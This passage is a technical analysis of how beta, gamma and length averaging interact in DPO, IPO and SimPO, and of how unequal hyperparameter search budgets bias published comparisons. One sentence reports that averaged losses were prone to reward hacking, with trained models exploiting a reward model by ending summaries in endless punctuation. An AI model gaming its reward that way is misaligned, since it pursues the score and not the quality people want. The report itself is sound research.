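Studies that tuned both kinds of loss offer a check on the conversion. Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, trained Llama 2 7B to summarise Reddit posts. Their best beta was 0.1 for DPO and 3 for averaged DPO, and 0.01 for IPO and 0.3 for averaged IPO, a factor of 30 in both cases. (Their main text describes the difference as tenfold.) The models' summaries were roughly 35 to 70 tokens long, and a factor of 30 is about as close to these lengths as the search could come, because neighbouring betas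 were about threefold apart. Gorbatovski and colleagues' best values, 0.003 for DPO and 1.0 for SimPO, have the ratio expected for responses of about 330 tokens.

In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) settled on a beta of 0.05 for DPO with Phi-3 Medium and found most of the best length-normalised runs between 1 and 2. Those values are 20 to 40 times as large, while responses from their best DPO model averaged 120 tokens. The way they chose 0.05 and the range they searched may explain the gap. They chose 0.05 as a compromise, because lower betas gave DPO higher scores but more variation between runs. Multiplying by 120 converts the lowest beta they tried, 0.01, to 1.2, which is within the range of the best length-normalised runs. It converts 0.05 to 6, but their search for length-normalised DPO stopped at 3.5.

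Ahrabian and colleagues also found that SimPO did better with betas below the usual 2.0 to 2.5, and recommend 1.0 or 1.5. They suspect this is because their training responses differ in average length from those of Meng and colleagues. The conversion supports this explanation if Ahrabian and colleagues' responses were shorter, because a beta of 2.0 at 300 tokens has the same effect as 0.8 at 120 tokens.

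### Where the conversion stops being exact

Real datasets contain responses of many lengths. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset have responses of 100 tokens and the other half 500. With $b = 5$, the equivalent DPO beta is 0.05 for the short pairs and 0.01 for the long ones. The mean length of 300 gives 0.017, which is wrong for both. Length-normalised DPO behaves like DPO with a smaller beta for longer pairs, so no sweep over constant betas can reproduce it.

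Lengths also differ within a pair, so each response has its own scale, $b/L_w$ or $b/L_l$. This can reverse the sign of the margin. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of a 300-token chosen response by 15 and that of a 100-token rejected response by 8. The DPO margin is +7, so DPO treats the pair as correctly ordered. Per token, the chosen response has gained 0.05 and the rejected one 0.08. The length-normalised margin is −0.03, so the same pair counts as wrongly ordered and gets more weight in the update.

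Averaging also changes how beta relates to the KL penalty. Grinsztajn and colleagues derive the averaged loss from a problem in which the penalty compares length-normalised versions of the trained model and the reference model. With $|y|$ for the length of a response, the optimum satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = |y|\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{b} - \log Z(x)\right)$$

Ordinary DPO has the same formula without the factor $|y|$. With averaging, if two responses to the same prompt have equal reward, their log-probabilities change in proportion to their lengths, so the change for a 600-token response is twice that for a 300-token response. Beta therefore no longer sets the weight of an ordinary KL penalty on whole responses.

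SimPO departs further from DPO because it has no reference model. Let $g_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model's own per-token gap, meaning the chosen response's average log-probability minus the rejected one's before training. The quantity inside SimPO's sigmoid is then

$$b(a_w - a_l) - \gamma = b\left[\frac{h(y_w)}{L_w} - \frac{h(y_l)}{L_l}\right] + b\,g_{\text{ref}} - \gamma$$

The first term is the scaled margin of length-normalised DPO, which is zero for every pair at the start of training. SimPO starts at $b\,g_{\text{ref}} - \gamma$, which differs from pair to pair. With a beta of 2.0 and a gamma of 1.6, a pair whose responses the reference model rates equally starts at −1.6. The sigmoid factor in its gradient is then 0.83, compared with 0.5 for every pair in DPO. Converting SimPO's beta to DPO units therefore gives the steepness of the loss, but the two methods still start from different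 points.

The same identity shows that length-normalised DPO is SimPO with a separate gamma for each pair, equal to $b\,g_{\text{ref}}$. In the invented pair from the first section, the reference model's averages are −1.0 and −1.5 per token, so $g_{\text{ref}} = 0.5$. At $b = 2$ the implied gamma is 1, so length-normalised DPO and SimPO with a gamma of 1 both give a loss of 0.55. If the reference model had favoured the rejected response by 0.5 per token, the implied gamma would be −1, while SimPO's would still be 1.

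Ahrabian and colleagues also make this connection, although their formula leaves out the factor $b$. They suggest that length-normalised DPO may be less sensitive to wrong labels because it puts less emphasis on pairs that the reference model does not already separate, but they did not test this.

### Gamma as a target per token

SimPO's loss reaches its midpoint, where the sigmoid equals one half, when $b(a_w - a_l) = \gamma$. The per-token gap at that point is $\gamma/b$. Training does not stop there, since the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, but $\gamma/b$ marks where the push on a pair has dropped to half its maximum. Meng and colleagues' published settings have quite different targets:

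| Setting | Beta | Gamma | Target gap per token, $\gamma/b$ | Equivalent ratio of token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.23 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, later version | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 1.35 |

The last column compares the geometric means of the token probabilities in the two responses. In the first row, the chosen response's mean must be 2.23 times the rejected response's mean to reach the midpoint.

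Changing beta alone also changes this target. If the later Llama 3 run had kept gamma at 1.4 when beta rose to 10, the target would have fallen from 0.56 to 0.14. At a beta of 0.1, the same gamma would set a target of 14 per token, a probability ratio of more than a million. A sweep over beta at fixed gamma therefore changes both beta and the target. To isolate the effect of beta, a researcher should hold the ratio of gamma to beta constant.

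Some papers report the ratio of gamma to beta directly. *GAW-PO* (2026), for example, uses a beta of 10 and a ratio of 0.3 for its SimPO baseline. Im and colleagues write the margin as beta times gamma, so their gamma is already the target per token. A gamma of 0.3 therefore means a target of 0.3 in Im and colleagues' notation, but 0.12 in Meng and colleagues' Mistral Instruct setting.

Setting gamma to zero lowered SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.5% to 16.8% for Mistral Base, but only from 32.1% to 30.9% for Mistral Instruct. The change removed a target of 0.80 for Mistral Base and only 0.12 for Mistral Instruct, which helps explain the difference.

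The same ratio matters for an experiment in *ξ-DPO* by Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026). They trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO on "low-gap" pairs, whose responses are similar in quality, and "high-gap" pairs, whose responses are easier to tell apart. GPT-4 judged the results.

| Data | Beta | Gamma | Target gap per token | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-gap | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.2% |
| Low-gap | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 46.9% |
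| Low-gap | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 49.5% |
| High-gap | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 31.5% |
| High-gap | 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 30.7% |
| High-gap | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 30.2% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that gamma matters far more on low-gap data. However, beta also differed between the two datasets, making the per-token targets five times as large in the low-gap runs. Training collapsed only at a target of 3.0, which requires chosen tokens to be about 20 times as probable as rejected ones. No high-gap run had a target above 0.6, so the results do not separate the effect of the data from that of the target.

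### Which pairs still produce gradients

Fan and colleagues' main argument about beta is that it filters the data. With $d = a_w - a_l$ for the per-token gap, the size of SimPO's gradient in $d$ is $b\,\sigma(\gamma - bd)$. As in DPO, a larger beta strengthens the push on wrongly ordered pairs and weakens it on pairs with a large positive gap. Fan and colleagues set gamma aside, which gives these values:

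| Per-token gap | Gradient at beta 2 | Gradient at beta 5 | Gradient at beta 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.46 | 4.62 | 9.93 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.0005 |

At a beta of 2, a pair with a gap of 0.5 gets about half the gradient of a pair with no gap. At a beta of 10, it gets about 1% and has almost no effect on training. These relative weights matter most under AdamW, which cancels most of the gradient's overall scale.

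On this account, a small beta suits low-gap data because most pairs sit near zero, where it spreads the gradient more evenly, while a large beta suits high-gap data because it concentrates training on the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. This agrees with what Wu, Xie and colleagues found for β-DPO, although Fan and colleagues did not test the mechanism separately. They also point out that using beta to strengthen the push on wrongly ordered pairs always weakens it on well-separated ones.

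Leaving out gamma overstates the strength of the filtering in SimPO. With a target of 0.3 per token, a pair with a gap of 0.5 has a gradient of 1.34 at a beta of 5 and 1.19 at a beta of 10, whereas the gradients in the table differ more than fivefold.

With gamma included, the gradient falls to a tenth of its maximum at a gap of $(\gamma + 2.2)/b$. That gap is 1.44 for the original Llama 3 Instruct setting and 0.52 for the later one. Pairs in the later setting therefore contribute little to training from a much smaller gap onwards, partly because the target is lower and partly because the loss is steeper.

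Fan and colleagues propose an objective, ξ-DPO, that removes beta:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\xi} = \left[\text{LeakyReLU}\left(\xi - \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}\right)\right]^2$$

Multiplying both averages by beta would leave the fraction unchanged, so beta cancels. LeakyReLU passes positive values through and shrinks negative ones to nearly zero, so pairs beyond the target $\xi$ have almost no effect. Training treats the denominator as a constant. Before training, Fan and colleagues set $\xi$ to the 95th percentile of the fraction's distribution for low-gap data and the 99.9th percentile for high-gap data.

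On four combinations of model and dataset, ξ-DPO's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 1.9 to 3.3 points higher than SimPO's. Varying the percentile between 90 and 95 on one low-gap dataset changed the win rate by about one point, as did varying it between 97 and 99.9 on a high-gap dataset. ξ-DPO has one parameter fewer than SimPO, but the user must still decide whether their data is low-gap or high-gap. Because the two tested ranges do not overlap, these results do not show how much a wrong decision would lower the win rate.

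### Whether averaging itself improves results

Meng and colleagues removed length averaging from SimPO to test its importance. The length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for Mistral Base and from 32.1% to 19.1% for Mistral Instruct, the largest drops in their ablations. Meng and colleagues describe the resulting text as long and repetitive. Average response length on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 26% for Mistral Base but fell by 6% for Mistral Instruct.

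The SimPO paper does not state which beta it used for the loss without averaging, or whether beta was retuned, and this could matter a great deal. If beta stayed at 2.0 for Mistral Base, it multiplied gaps in total log-probability, which for 300-token responses is like using a beta of 600 in SimPO. The target gap would shrink from 0.8 per token to 0.8 for the whole response. A chosen response only 0.01 per token ahead would have a total gap of 3, and its gradient would be about 1% of the maximum. Nearly every correctly ordered pair would then have almost no effect on training, while the other pairs would have gradients close to the maximum.

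When both responses are 300 tokens long, the loss without averaging matches the averaged one if beta is 0.0067 and gamma stays at 1.6. An ablation near those values would isolate the effect of averaging.

There is other evidence that averaging matters for a method without a reference model. If two responses of 200 and 300 tokens both have an average log-probability of −1 per token, their total log-probabilities differ by 100 before training begins. DPO removes most of this difference by subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities, but SimPO has no reference model, so the difference remains unless it averages over length.

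The published method CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) is close to the ablated loss. It uses total log-probabilities without a reference model, has no gamma and adds an SFT term. Meng and colleagues tuned CPO's beta between 0.01 and 0.1, a sensible range for total log-probabilities, but its win rate was only 9.8% for Mistral Base and 23.8% for Mistral Instruct. Averaging therefore probably does help SimPO, but the size of the drop in the ablation is unreliable without knowing which beta was used.

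The evidence for DPO is mixed. When Meng and colleagues added averaging to DPO, its win rate rose from 15.1% to 21.0% for Mistral Base, almost level with SimPO, but fell from 26.8% to 21.7% for Mistral Instruct. They attribute the difference to the data, since chosen and rejected responses differ more in length in the Base dataset. This plausibly explains the gain but not the loss. If the two responses in each Instruct pair were equally long, averaging would only rescale beta, by a factor that depends on the pair's length. The 5-point loss may therefore come from a poor choice of beta. Meng and colleagues do not report beta for these runs either.

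Grinsztajn and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by tuning beta separately for each loss. The averaged and ordinary versions of DPO and IPO ended with similar rewards. During the first one and a half epochs, the averaged versions earned higher rewards for summaries of the same length. Later they were more prone to reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the reward model, for instance by ending summaries with endless punctuation. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so the study measures how well each loss fits that model's preferences, which may differ from human preferences.

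### Length-normalised DPO in Tülu 3 and later work

Length-normalised DPO became widely used through Tülu 3, an open recipe for training language models after pretraining. *Tulu 3* (2024) compares several losses on the UltraFeedback dataset, starting from an early SFT model with an average benchmark score of 55.7. The runs with DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO were:

| Method | Beta | Learning rate | Epochs | Batch size | Average score |
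|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO, $\gamma/b = 0.5$ | 2 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1 | 128 | 51.8 |
| SimPO, $\gamma/b = 0.3$ | 10 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1 | 128 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 0.1 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 2 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 32 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 32 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 10 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
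| Length-normalised DPO | 15 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 32 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 32 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1 | 32 | **57.3** |

*Tulu 3* concludes that length-normalised DPO performs best. That method's two highest scores came from lowering the learning rate and from training for one epoch, and the paper's table has no DPO run with either change. Among the runs with the same learning rate, number of epochs and batch size, DPO scored 55.2 and length-normalised DPO scored between 46.8 and 55.7.

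The scores rise steadily as beta increases from 2 to 15. For a 300-token response, DPO's beta of 0.1 corresponds to a length-normalised beta of 30, so its score of 55.2 fits a curve that has levelled off by that point. The results are consistent with averaging rewards over response length making no difference, and with shorter or gentler training helping both methods.

The final Tülu 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters both had a beta of 5, and later projects have mostly kept it:

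- *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) searched 5 and 10.
- *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used 5 for seven models and 0.5 for OLMo-2-1B, the smallest.
- *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 5 for three models, two of which write out long reasoning before they answer.
- *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also used 5 to train OLMo 2 7B.

*Olmo 3* describes sweeps over the learning rate and dataset size, with everything else, including beta, fixed. A fixed beta of 5 matches a DPO beta of 0.017 for a 300-token response but 0.001 for one of 5,000 tokens, a length that written-out reasoning can easily reach. Grinsztajn and colleagues suggest that averaging might make the best beta depend less on the dataset, particularly when lengths vary, but their experiment did not test this.

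Some descriptions make it hard to tell which loss a paper used. *SmolTulu* (2024) reports length-normalised DPO with a beta of 5, but its printed formula doesn't divide by length. For 300-token responses, using that formula with a beta of 5 would make the effective beta 300 times too large. *When Data is the Algorithm* calls the DPO objective inherently length-normalised and cites the original DPO paper, whose loss uses totals rather than averages. A beta above 1 suggests that the loss may be averaged, since such values are typical of averaged losses and unusually high for ordinary DPO.

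### The averaging error in IPO

The choice between sums and averages has also affected published software. TRL, Hugging Face's widely used library for preference training, at first summed log-probabilities in its IPO loss. Hugging Face later treated this as an error and switched to averages. Grinsztajn and colleagues, including Azar, the first author of the IPO paper, confirm that TRL's version averages and cite the code change. In its guide to preference methods, *RLHF and alternatives*, Argilla told readers to use TRL's development version for IPO because of "a discrepancy". This is consistent with the summing error, but Argilla did not specify the problem in the guide.

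Whether the sums were wrong depends on the standard used. They match the formula that Azar and colleagues published, which uses the log-probability of the whole response. The experiments in that paper had single actions, so response length never came up. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite TRL's averaging as an example of code that differs from the published article.

At $\tau = 0.1$, IPO's target margin is 5, whether log-ratios are summed or averaged over tokens. With sums, a pair of 300-token responses reaches it at a gap of 0.017 per token. With averages, the gap must be 5 per token, or 1,500 in total, which is a probability ratio of about 148 at every token. A model is unlikely to get close to that, so training would keep widening the gap, and IPO would lose the finite stopping point that motivated it.

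An IPO baseline is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which version it used. *GAW-PO* sets $\tau$ to 0.1 because that is its beta for DPO, noting that the IPO paper has no recipe for language models. The resulting IPO target is modest with sums but almost unreachable with averages. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* explains that a user can switch from DPO to IPO by changing one option, `loss_type`, which makes the mistake easy. If the user leaves beta's value unchanged, the switch changes its units as well as the loss.

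## Search ranges and unequal tuning budgets

Getting the units of beta right lets a researcher start each method's search in a sensible place, but the outcome then depends on how far each search extends and how many configurations it covers. Both often differ between methods in the same table of results, usually in favour of the new method. SimPO is a useful example because its paper lists the search ranges for all nine methods it compares.

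### SimPO's lead over DPO

Meng and colleagues compared the methods on two Base and two Instruct models. These are the win rates in per cent:

| Setting | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled), DPO | SimPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

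SimPO led DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 1.2 to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval 2, it also beat the best other method by at least 3.6 points in every setting.

Meng and colleagues argue that earlier research may have underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported baselines below their best. After preliminary trials, they fixed the batch size at 128 and trained for one epoch, which generally worked best for all methods. They then searched four learning rates for each method, from $3 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$. For Llama 3 Base, they chose the sampling temperature with a DPO model and kept it for every other method, which if anything favours DPO.

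The number of values Meng and colleagues list for the other parameters varies by method. Of the methods in this table, RRHF and SLiC-HF are older ranking losses, and R-DPO is DPO with an added term for response length.

| Method | Listed values, apart from learning rate | Configurations with four learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, CPO, KTO | 3 | 12 each |
| IPO, ORPO, RRHF | 4 | 16 each |
| R-DPO | 3 × 4 | 48 |
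| SimPO | 2 × 6 | 48 |
| SLiC-HF | 4 × 4 | 64 |

Meng and colleagues do not say that they ran every combination, so the real numbers may be lower. The table also leaves out any exploratory runs. SimPO's two listed betas, 2.0 and 2.5, are very close together for a new method's parameter, which suggests that earlier runs had already narrowed the range.

Unequal search grids are still common. In 2026, Im and colleagues listed hyperparameter values that allow 9 configurations for DPO, 45 for SimPO, and 45 and 48 for their own two methods.

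### What the extra trials are worth

The best of many trials tends to score higher than the best of a few, even when two methods are equally good. Suppose every configuration's score is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation $s$. The best of $n$ draws then exceeds the mean by an average of

$$s\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, n\,\phi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. This comes to $1.63s$ for 12 draws and $2.23s$ for 48, so a method with SimPO's grid would beat an equally good method with DPO's grid by about $0.60s$. The returns diminish quickly, and going from 48 draws to 64 adds only another $0.11s$.

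The size of that advantage in points depends on the spread of the scores. For the Llama 3 Base models, Meng and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.2 points in the measured win rate. If configurations differed only by that much, SimPO's advantage would be about 0.7 points. A spread of 3 points would give an advantage of 1.8 points. The spread would have to be 6.3 points to explain the whole 3.8-point lead on Llama 3 Base.

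Spreads that large do occur; in a later experiment, changing the learning rate alone moved SimPO's win rate by 15 points. But DPO and SimPO were tuned over the same four learning rates, so the learning rate gave SimPO no extra chances. If its effect adds to the effects of the other parameters, we should compare the best of 3 settings for DPO with the best of 12 for SimPO. SimPO's advantage from extra trials is then $0.78s$, where $s$ is now the spread across beta and gamma, and $s$ would have to be 4.9 points to explain the lead. That seems too high, because even setting gamma to zero, which is outside the searched range, lowered the win rate by at most 4.7 points. With a spread of 2 points, extra trials would account for 1.6 points of the 3.8-point lead.

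Even this is probably generous, because neighbouring configurations tend to do well or badly together, so 12 of them are less likely to include a high score than 12 independent draws. The spread in scores can come from noisy scoring or from real differences in quality between configurations. If it comes from noise, the chosen model's advantage disappears when someone scores it afresh, which is one reason not to choose configurations on the test benchmark. If the configurations differ in quality, the chosen model really is better, but DPO might have caught up with a longer search.

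Tuning budget alone does not explain SimPO's lead. R-DPO has the same betas and learning rates as DPO, plus four values for its length term, so it has four times as many configurations. Its length-controlled win rates differed from DPO's by +2.3, +0.5, −0.6 and +0.8 points in the four settings, an average gain of less than one point. SimPO beat R-DPO by 3.6 to 4.8 points with the same number of configurations. SLiC-HF had the largest grid and lost to DPO in every setting.

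However, the number of configurations can overstate how thorough a search was. R-DPO adds $\alpha(L_w - L_l)$ inside the sigmoid, where $L_w$ and $L_l$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, and the listed values of $\alpha$ run from 0.05 to 1. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, measured the length differences in UltraFeedback, the dataset used in the Base settings. On average, the two responses in a pair differ by 46.5% of the longer one's length, or about 140 tokens if the longer one has 300. If the chosen response is longer by that much, the added term is 7 at the smallest $\alpha$ and 140 at the largest. Even a term of 7 makes the sigmoid factor in the gradient start below 0.001 instead of at 0.5, so the pair has almost no effect on training. Some of R-DPO's 48 configurations therefore probably had little chance of performing well, and a lower range for $\alpha$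 might have improved its results.

### Best values at the edge of a range

A best value inside the search range has worse results on both sides, but if it is at the end of the range, the score may still have been rising where the search stopped. A wider range could then only have increased the lead of a winning method, but it might have changed the ranking if the method was a losing baseline.

Several of the values chosen for SimPO were at an end of their search range. This was always true of beta, because only two values were listed. The best gamma was the highest listed for Mistral Base and the lowest for Mistral Instruct. The best learning rate was the lowest listed for Mistral Base and the highest for Llama 3 Instruct. Only Llama 3 Base had both gamma and the learning rate inside their ranges.

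Meng and colleagues later reported that a beta of 10, four times the top of their original range, works better in some settings, such as Llama 3 Instruct. They used this value when they relabelled the Llama 3 Instruct data with a stronger reward model, and SimPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 44.7% to 53.7%. DPO's also rose on the relabelled data, from 40.3% to 48.2%, so the new labels probably account for most of SimPO's gain.

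The same setup shows how much the limits of a search range can matter. Meng and colleagues trained SimPO at three learning rates and also tested the models on school mathematics (GSM) and general knowledge (MMLU). The scores are percentages.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, $4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
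| SimPO, $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, $10^{-6}$ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, SimPO's win rate was 5.5 points above DPO's 48.2%. If the search had stopped at $5 \times 10^{-7}$, SimPO would have finished 3.6 points below DPO. SimPO's win rate was still rising at the highest learning rate tested, so an even higher one might have scored better. But mathematics accuracy had already fallen by 21 points, and someone who selected models on GSM would have chosen the lowest of the three learning rates.

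Gemma 2 9B is less sensitive. SimPO scored 71.7%, 72.4% (at the middle learning rate) and 71.0% with it, all above DPO's 67.8%. Meng and colleagues do not describe how they tuned that DPO run.

Meng and colleagues may not have searched low enough values of beta for DPO. The lowest they listed was 0.01, and in their Mistral Base experiments a smaller beta could improve the AlpacaEval 2 score. Pan and colleagues went down to 0.005 and found that value best for both of their Base models. Since 0.005 was the lowest value they tried, the best beta for DPO could be even lower.

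Later papers have similar problems with SimPO. In *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026), a random search for SimPO chose a beta of 1 and a gamma of 1.0 for both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and each was the lowest value in its search range. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) starts with a beta of 0.1 for every objective and then tries 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5. However, SimPO's beta is in different units, and the lowest value that Meng and colleagues searched is four times the highest value tried here. The SimPO scores in that paper are therefore weak evidence of how well SimPO can perform.

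*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* avoids that mistake by searching SimPO betas from 2 to 10. SimPO averaged 62.4 over eleven benchmarks, against 63.4 for DPO, and scored 28.4 on AlpacaEval 2, against 36.1 for DPO. The weak point of this search is its learning rates, which ran from $5 \times 10^{-8}$ to $3 \times 10^{-7}$. The highest of these was the lowest that Meng and colleagues had tried. SimPO gained a lot from higher rates on Llama 3 Instruct, so this range may explain why it lost to DPO here, although the data and the starting model were different.

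### Expected best score at a given budget

A reader who knows only each method's best score cannot separate the method from the search. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the score that a researcher could expect from the best of $n$ trials, for every $n$ up to the number actually run. If the trials are random draws from the search space, the existing scores are enough to estimate it:

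$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\left[\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\right]$$

Here $\hat{P}(V \le v)$ is the share of observed scores that are $v$ or lower. Raising it to the power $n$ gives the chance that all $n$ trials score $v$ or lower. Subtracting the chance that they all score below $v$ leaves the chance that the best score is exactly $v$.

Take method C from the invented example in the first section, whose six configurations scored 14, 15, 17, 18, 20 and 29. With three trials, the chance of finding the 29 is $1 - (5/6)^3 = 0.42$, and the formula gives an expected best score of 23.0. The first section gave 24.05 because it assumed three different configurations, whereas the formula allows the same one to come up twice. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula is biased, with errors that tend to be negative, and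 derived an unbiased alternative. Averaging over all sets of $n$ different configurations removes the bias. For the three invented methods it gives:

| Trials | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **23.8** | 23.2 | 18.8 |
| 2 | 24.3 | **24.9** | 21.9 |
| 3 | 24.5 | **25.9** | 24.1 |
| 4 | 24.7 | **26.5** | 25.9 |
| 5 | 24.8 | 26.8 | **27.5** |
| 6 | 25.0 | 27.0 | **29.0** |

Method A is best with one trial, B with two to four, and C with five or more. Making such a table requires no extra training.

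Real rankings also change with the tuning budget. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random configurations each of logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) and a convolutional neural network on a sentiment classification task. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets below ten trials, and the neural network overtook it after that. They also retrained four published models for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the top model again changed with the budget. The simplest model needed about 2 trials to match its published accuracy, while the newly proposed one needed about 20.

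In their view, giving every method the same number of trials does not make a comparison fair, because one method may have more parameters to set or take longer to train. In the sentiment example, a neural network run took 39 seconds on a GPU and a logistic regression run took 1.6 seconds on a CPU. Researchers may also know from experience which parameter values to try for an older method, an advantage equivalent to many uncounted trials.

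If the method with the larger tuning budget wins, the budget could be the reason, but if the method with the smaller budget wins, more trials for it could only strengthen the result. By this rule, one of the less noticed findings in the SimPO paper is firmer than the headline result. DPO, with 12 listed configurations, had a higher length-controlled win rate in all four settings than IPO, ORPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF, which had 16 to 64 each. The rule assumes that each search range was reasonable. If the range for one of the losing methods was badly placed, a better range could still change that method's rank.

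The problem is older than preference optimisation. In 2018 Lucic and colleagues compared variants of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by competing with a second network, and found no clear winner once each variant had a large enough search. The same year, Melis and colleagues gave an LSTM, an older type of language model, 1,500 rounds of automated tuning and found that it outperformed more recent designs.

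Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameter values, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the search ranges. Meng and colleagues did much better by listing their search ranges.

### Best and typical configurations

Ahrabian and colleagues used about 86,000 GPU-hours to study which preference-optimisation method a practitioner with a limited budget should choose. They trained Phi-3 Medium on a safety and helpfulness dataset, tested it on prompts from another dataset, and scored the responses with a separate reward model. Every method had the same choices of learning rate and number of epochs. For the remaining hyperparameters, DPO had 5 settings, length-normalised DPO had 6 and SimPO had 24.

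At their best settings, the three methods performed similarly. DPO's average reward was 1.6, length-normalised DPO's was 0.3% higher, and SimPO's was 2.7% higher. In direct comparisons, SimPO's response beat DPO's for 51.1% of prompts and lost for 47.5%. SimPO's larger search grid would by itself tend to produce a small lead like this.

The gap widened further down the ranking. When Ahrabian and colleagues compared the configurations at each method's 75th percentile, DPO beat SimPO on only 44.3% of prompts. SimPO and length-normalised DPO also had better average scores than DPO across all configurations. The researchers recommend starting with SimPO, largely because its results depend less on the settings.

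That conclusion depends on the ranges. DPO's betas ran from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, while SimPO's ran only from 1.0 to 2.5. At 120 tokens, the average response length of the best DPO model, SimPO's range is equivalent to DPO betas of about 0.008 to 0.021, and length-normalised DPO's range of 1.0 to 3.5 is equivalent to about 0.008 to 0.029. Four of DPO's five betas were therefore higher than any equivalent beta tested for the other two methods. Many DPO runs learned little beyond the SFT model, and DPO scored higher at low betas, both of which fit this explanation.

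It may not be the full explanation, since low betas also made DPO's results more variable. A fairer test of robustness would give all three methods the same range after conversion. The study's result is still useful to practitioners who follow the customary ranges, because those are the ranges it tested.

The ranges also explain an apparent disagreement about SimPO. Ahrabian and colleagues found that results varied little across its beta and gamma values, while Fan and colleagues describe the two parameters as difficult to set. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, SimPO collapsed only at a target gap of 3.0 per token. The largest target in Ahrabian and colleagues' grid was 1.6. Both findings are consistent with SimPO tolerating moderate changes but collapsing when the target is far too high.

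### Searching in two stages

A complete grid grows quickly, so some researchers tune parameters in stages. Pan and colleagues first fixed the learning rate at $6 \times 10^{-7}$ and tried seven betas for DPO and twelve combinations of beta and gamma for SimPO. They then tried four more learning rates with the best two settings for each method. This took 15 runs for DPO and 20 for SimPO, while a complete grid over all five learning rates would have taken 35 and 60. The budgets are also much closer to equal than the 12 and 48 configurations in the SimPO paper.

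The saving comes at a price, because the best beta depends on the learning rate. These invented win rates show what can go wrong:

| Beta | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 14 | 18 | **25** |
| 0.01 | 17 | 20 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 21 | 20 |

At the middle learning rate, the two best betas are 0.05 and 0.01, so the search discards 0.005. The second stage then reaches a best score of 22 and misses the 25. Carrying forward only the best beta would have given 21.

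With this procedure Pan and colleagues obtained a mixed result. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

| Model | DPO | SimPO | Best beta for DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Base | 10.5 | **13.1** | 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 24.8 | **34.7** | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | **36.3** | 33.8 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | **52.2** | 51.7 | 0.01 |

SimPO won clearly on the Base models, and DPO won narrowly on the Instruct models. Pan and colleagues suggest that the data may explain the difference. They generated the Instruct pairs with the models themselves, and the two responses in those pairs differ less in length, so averaging over length helps less.

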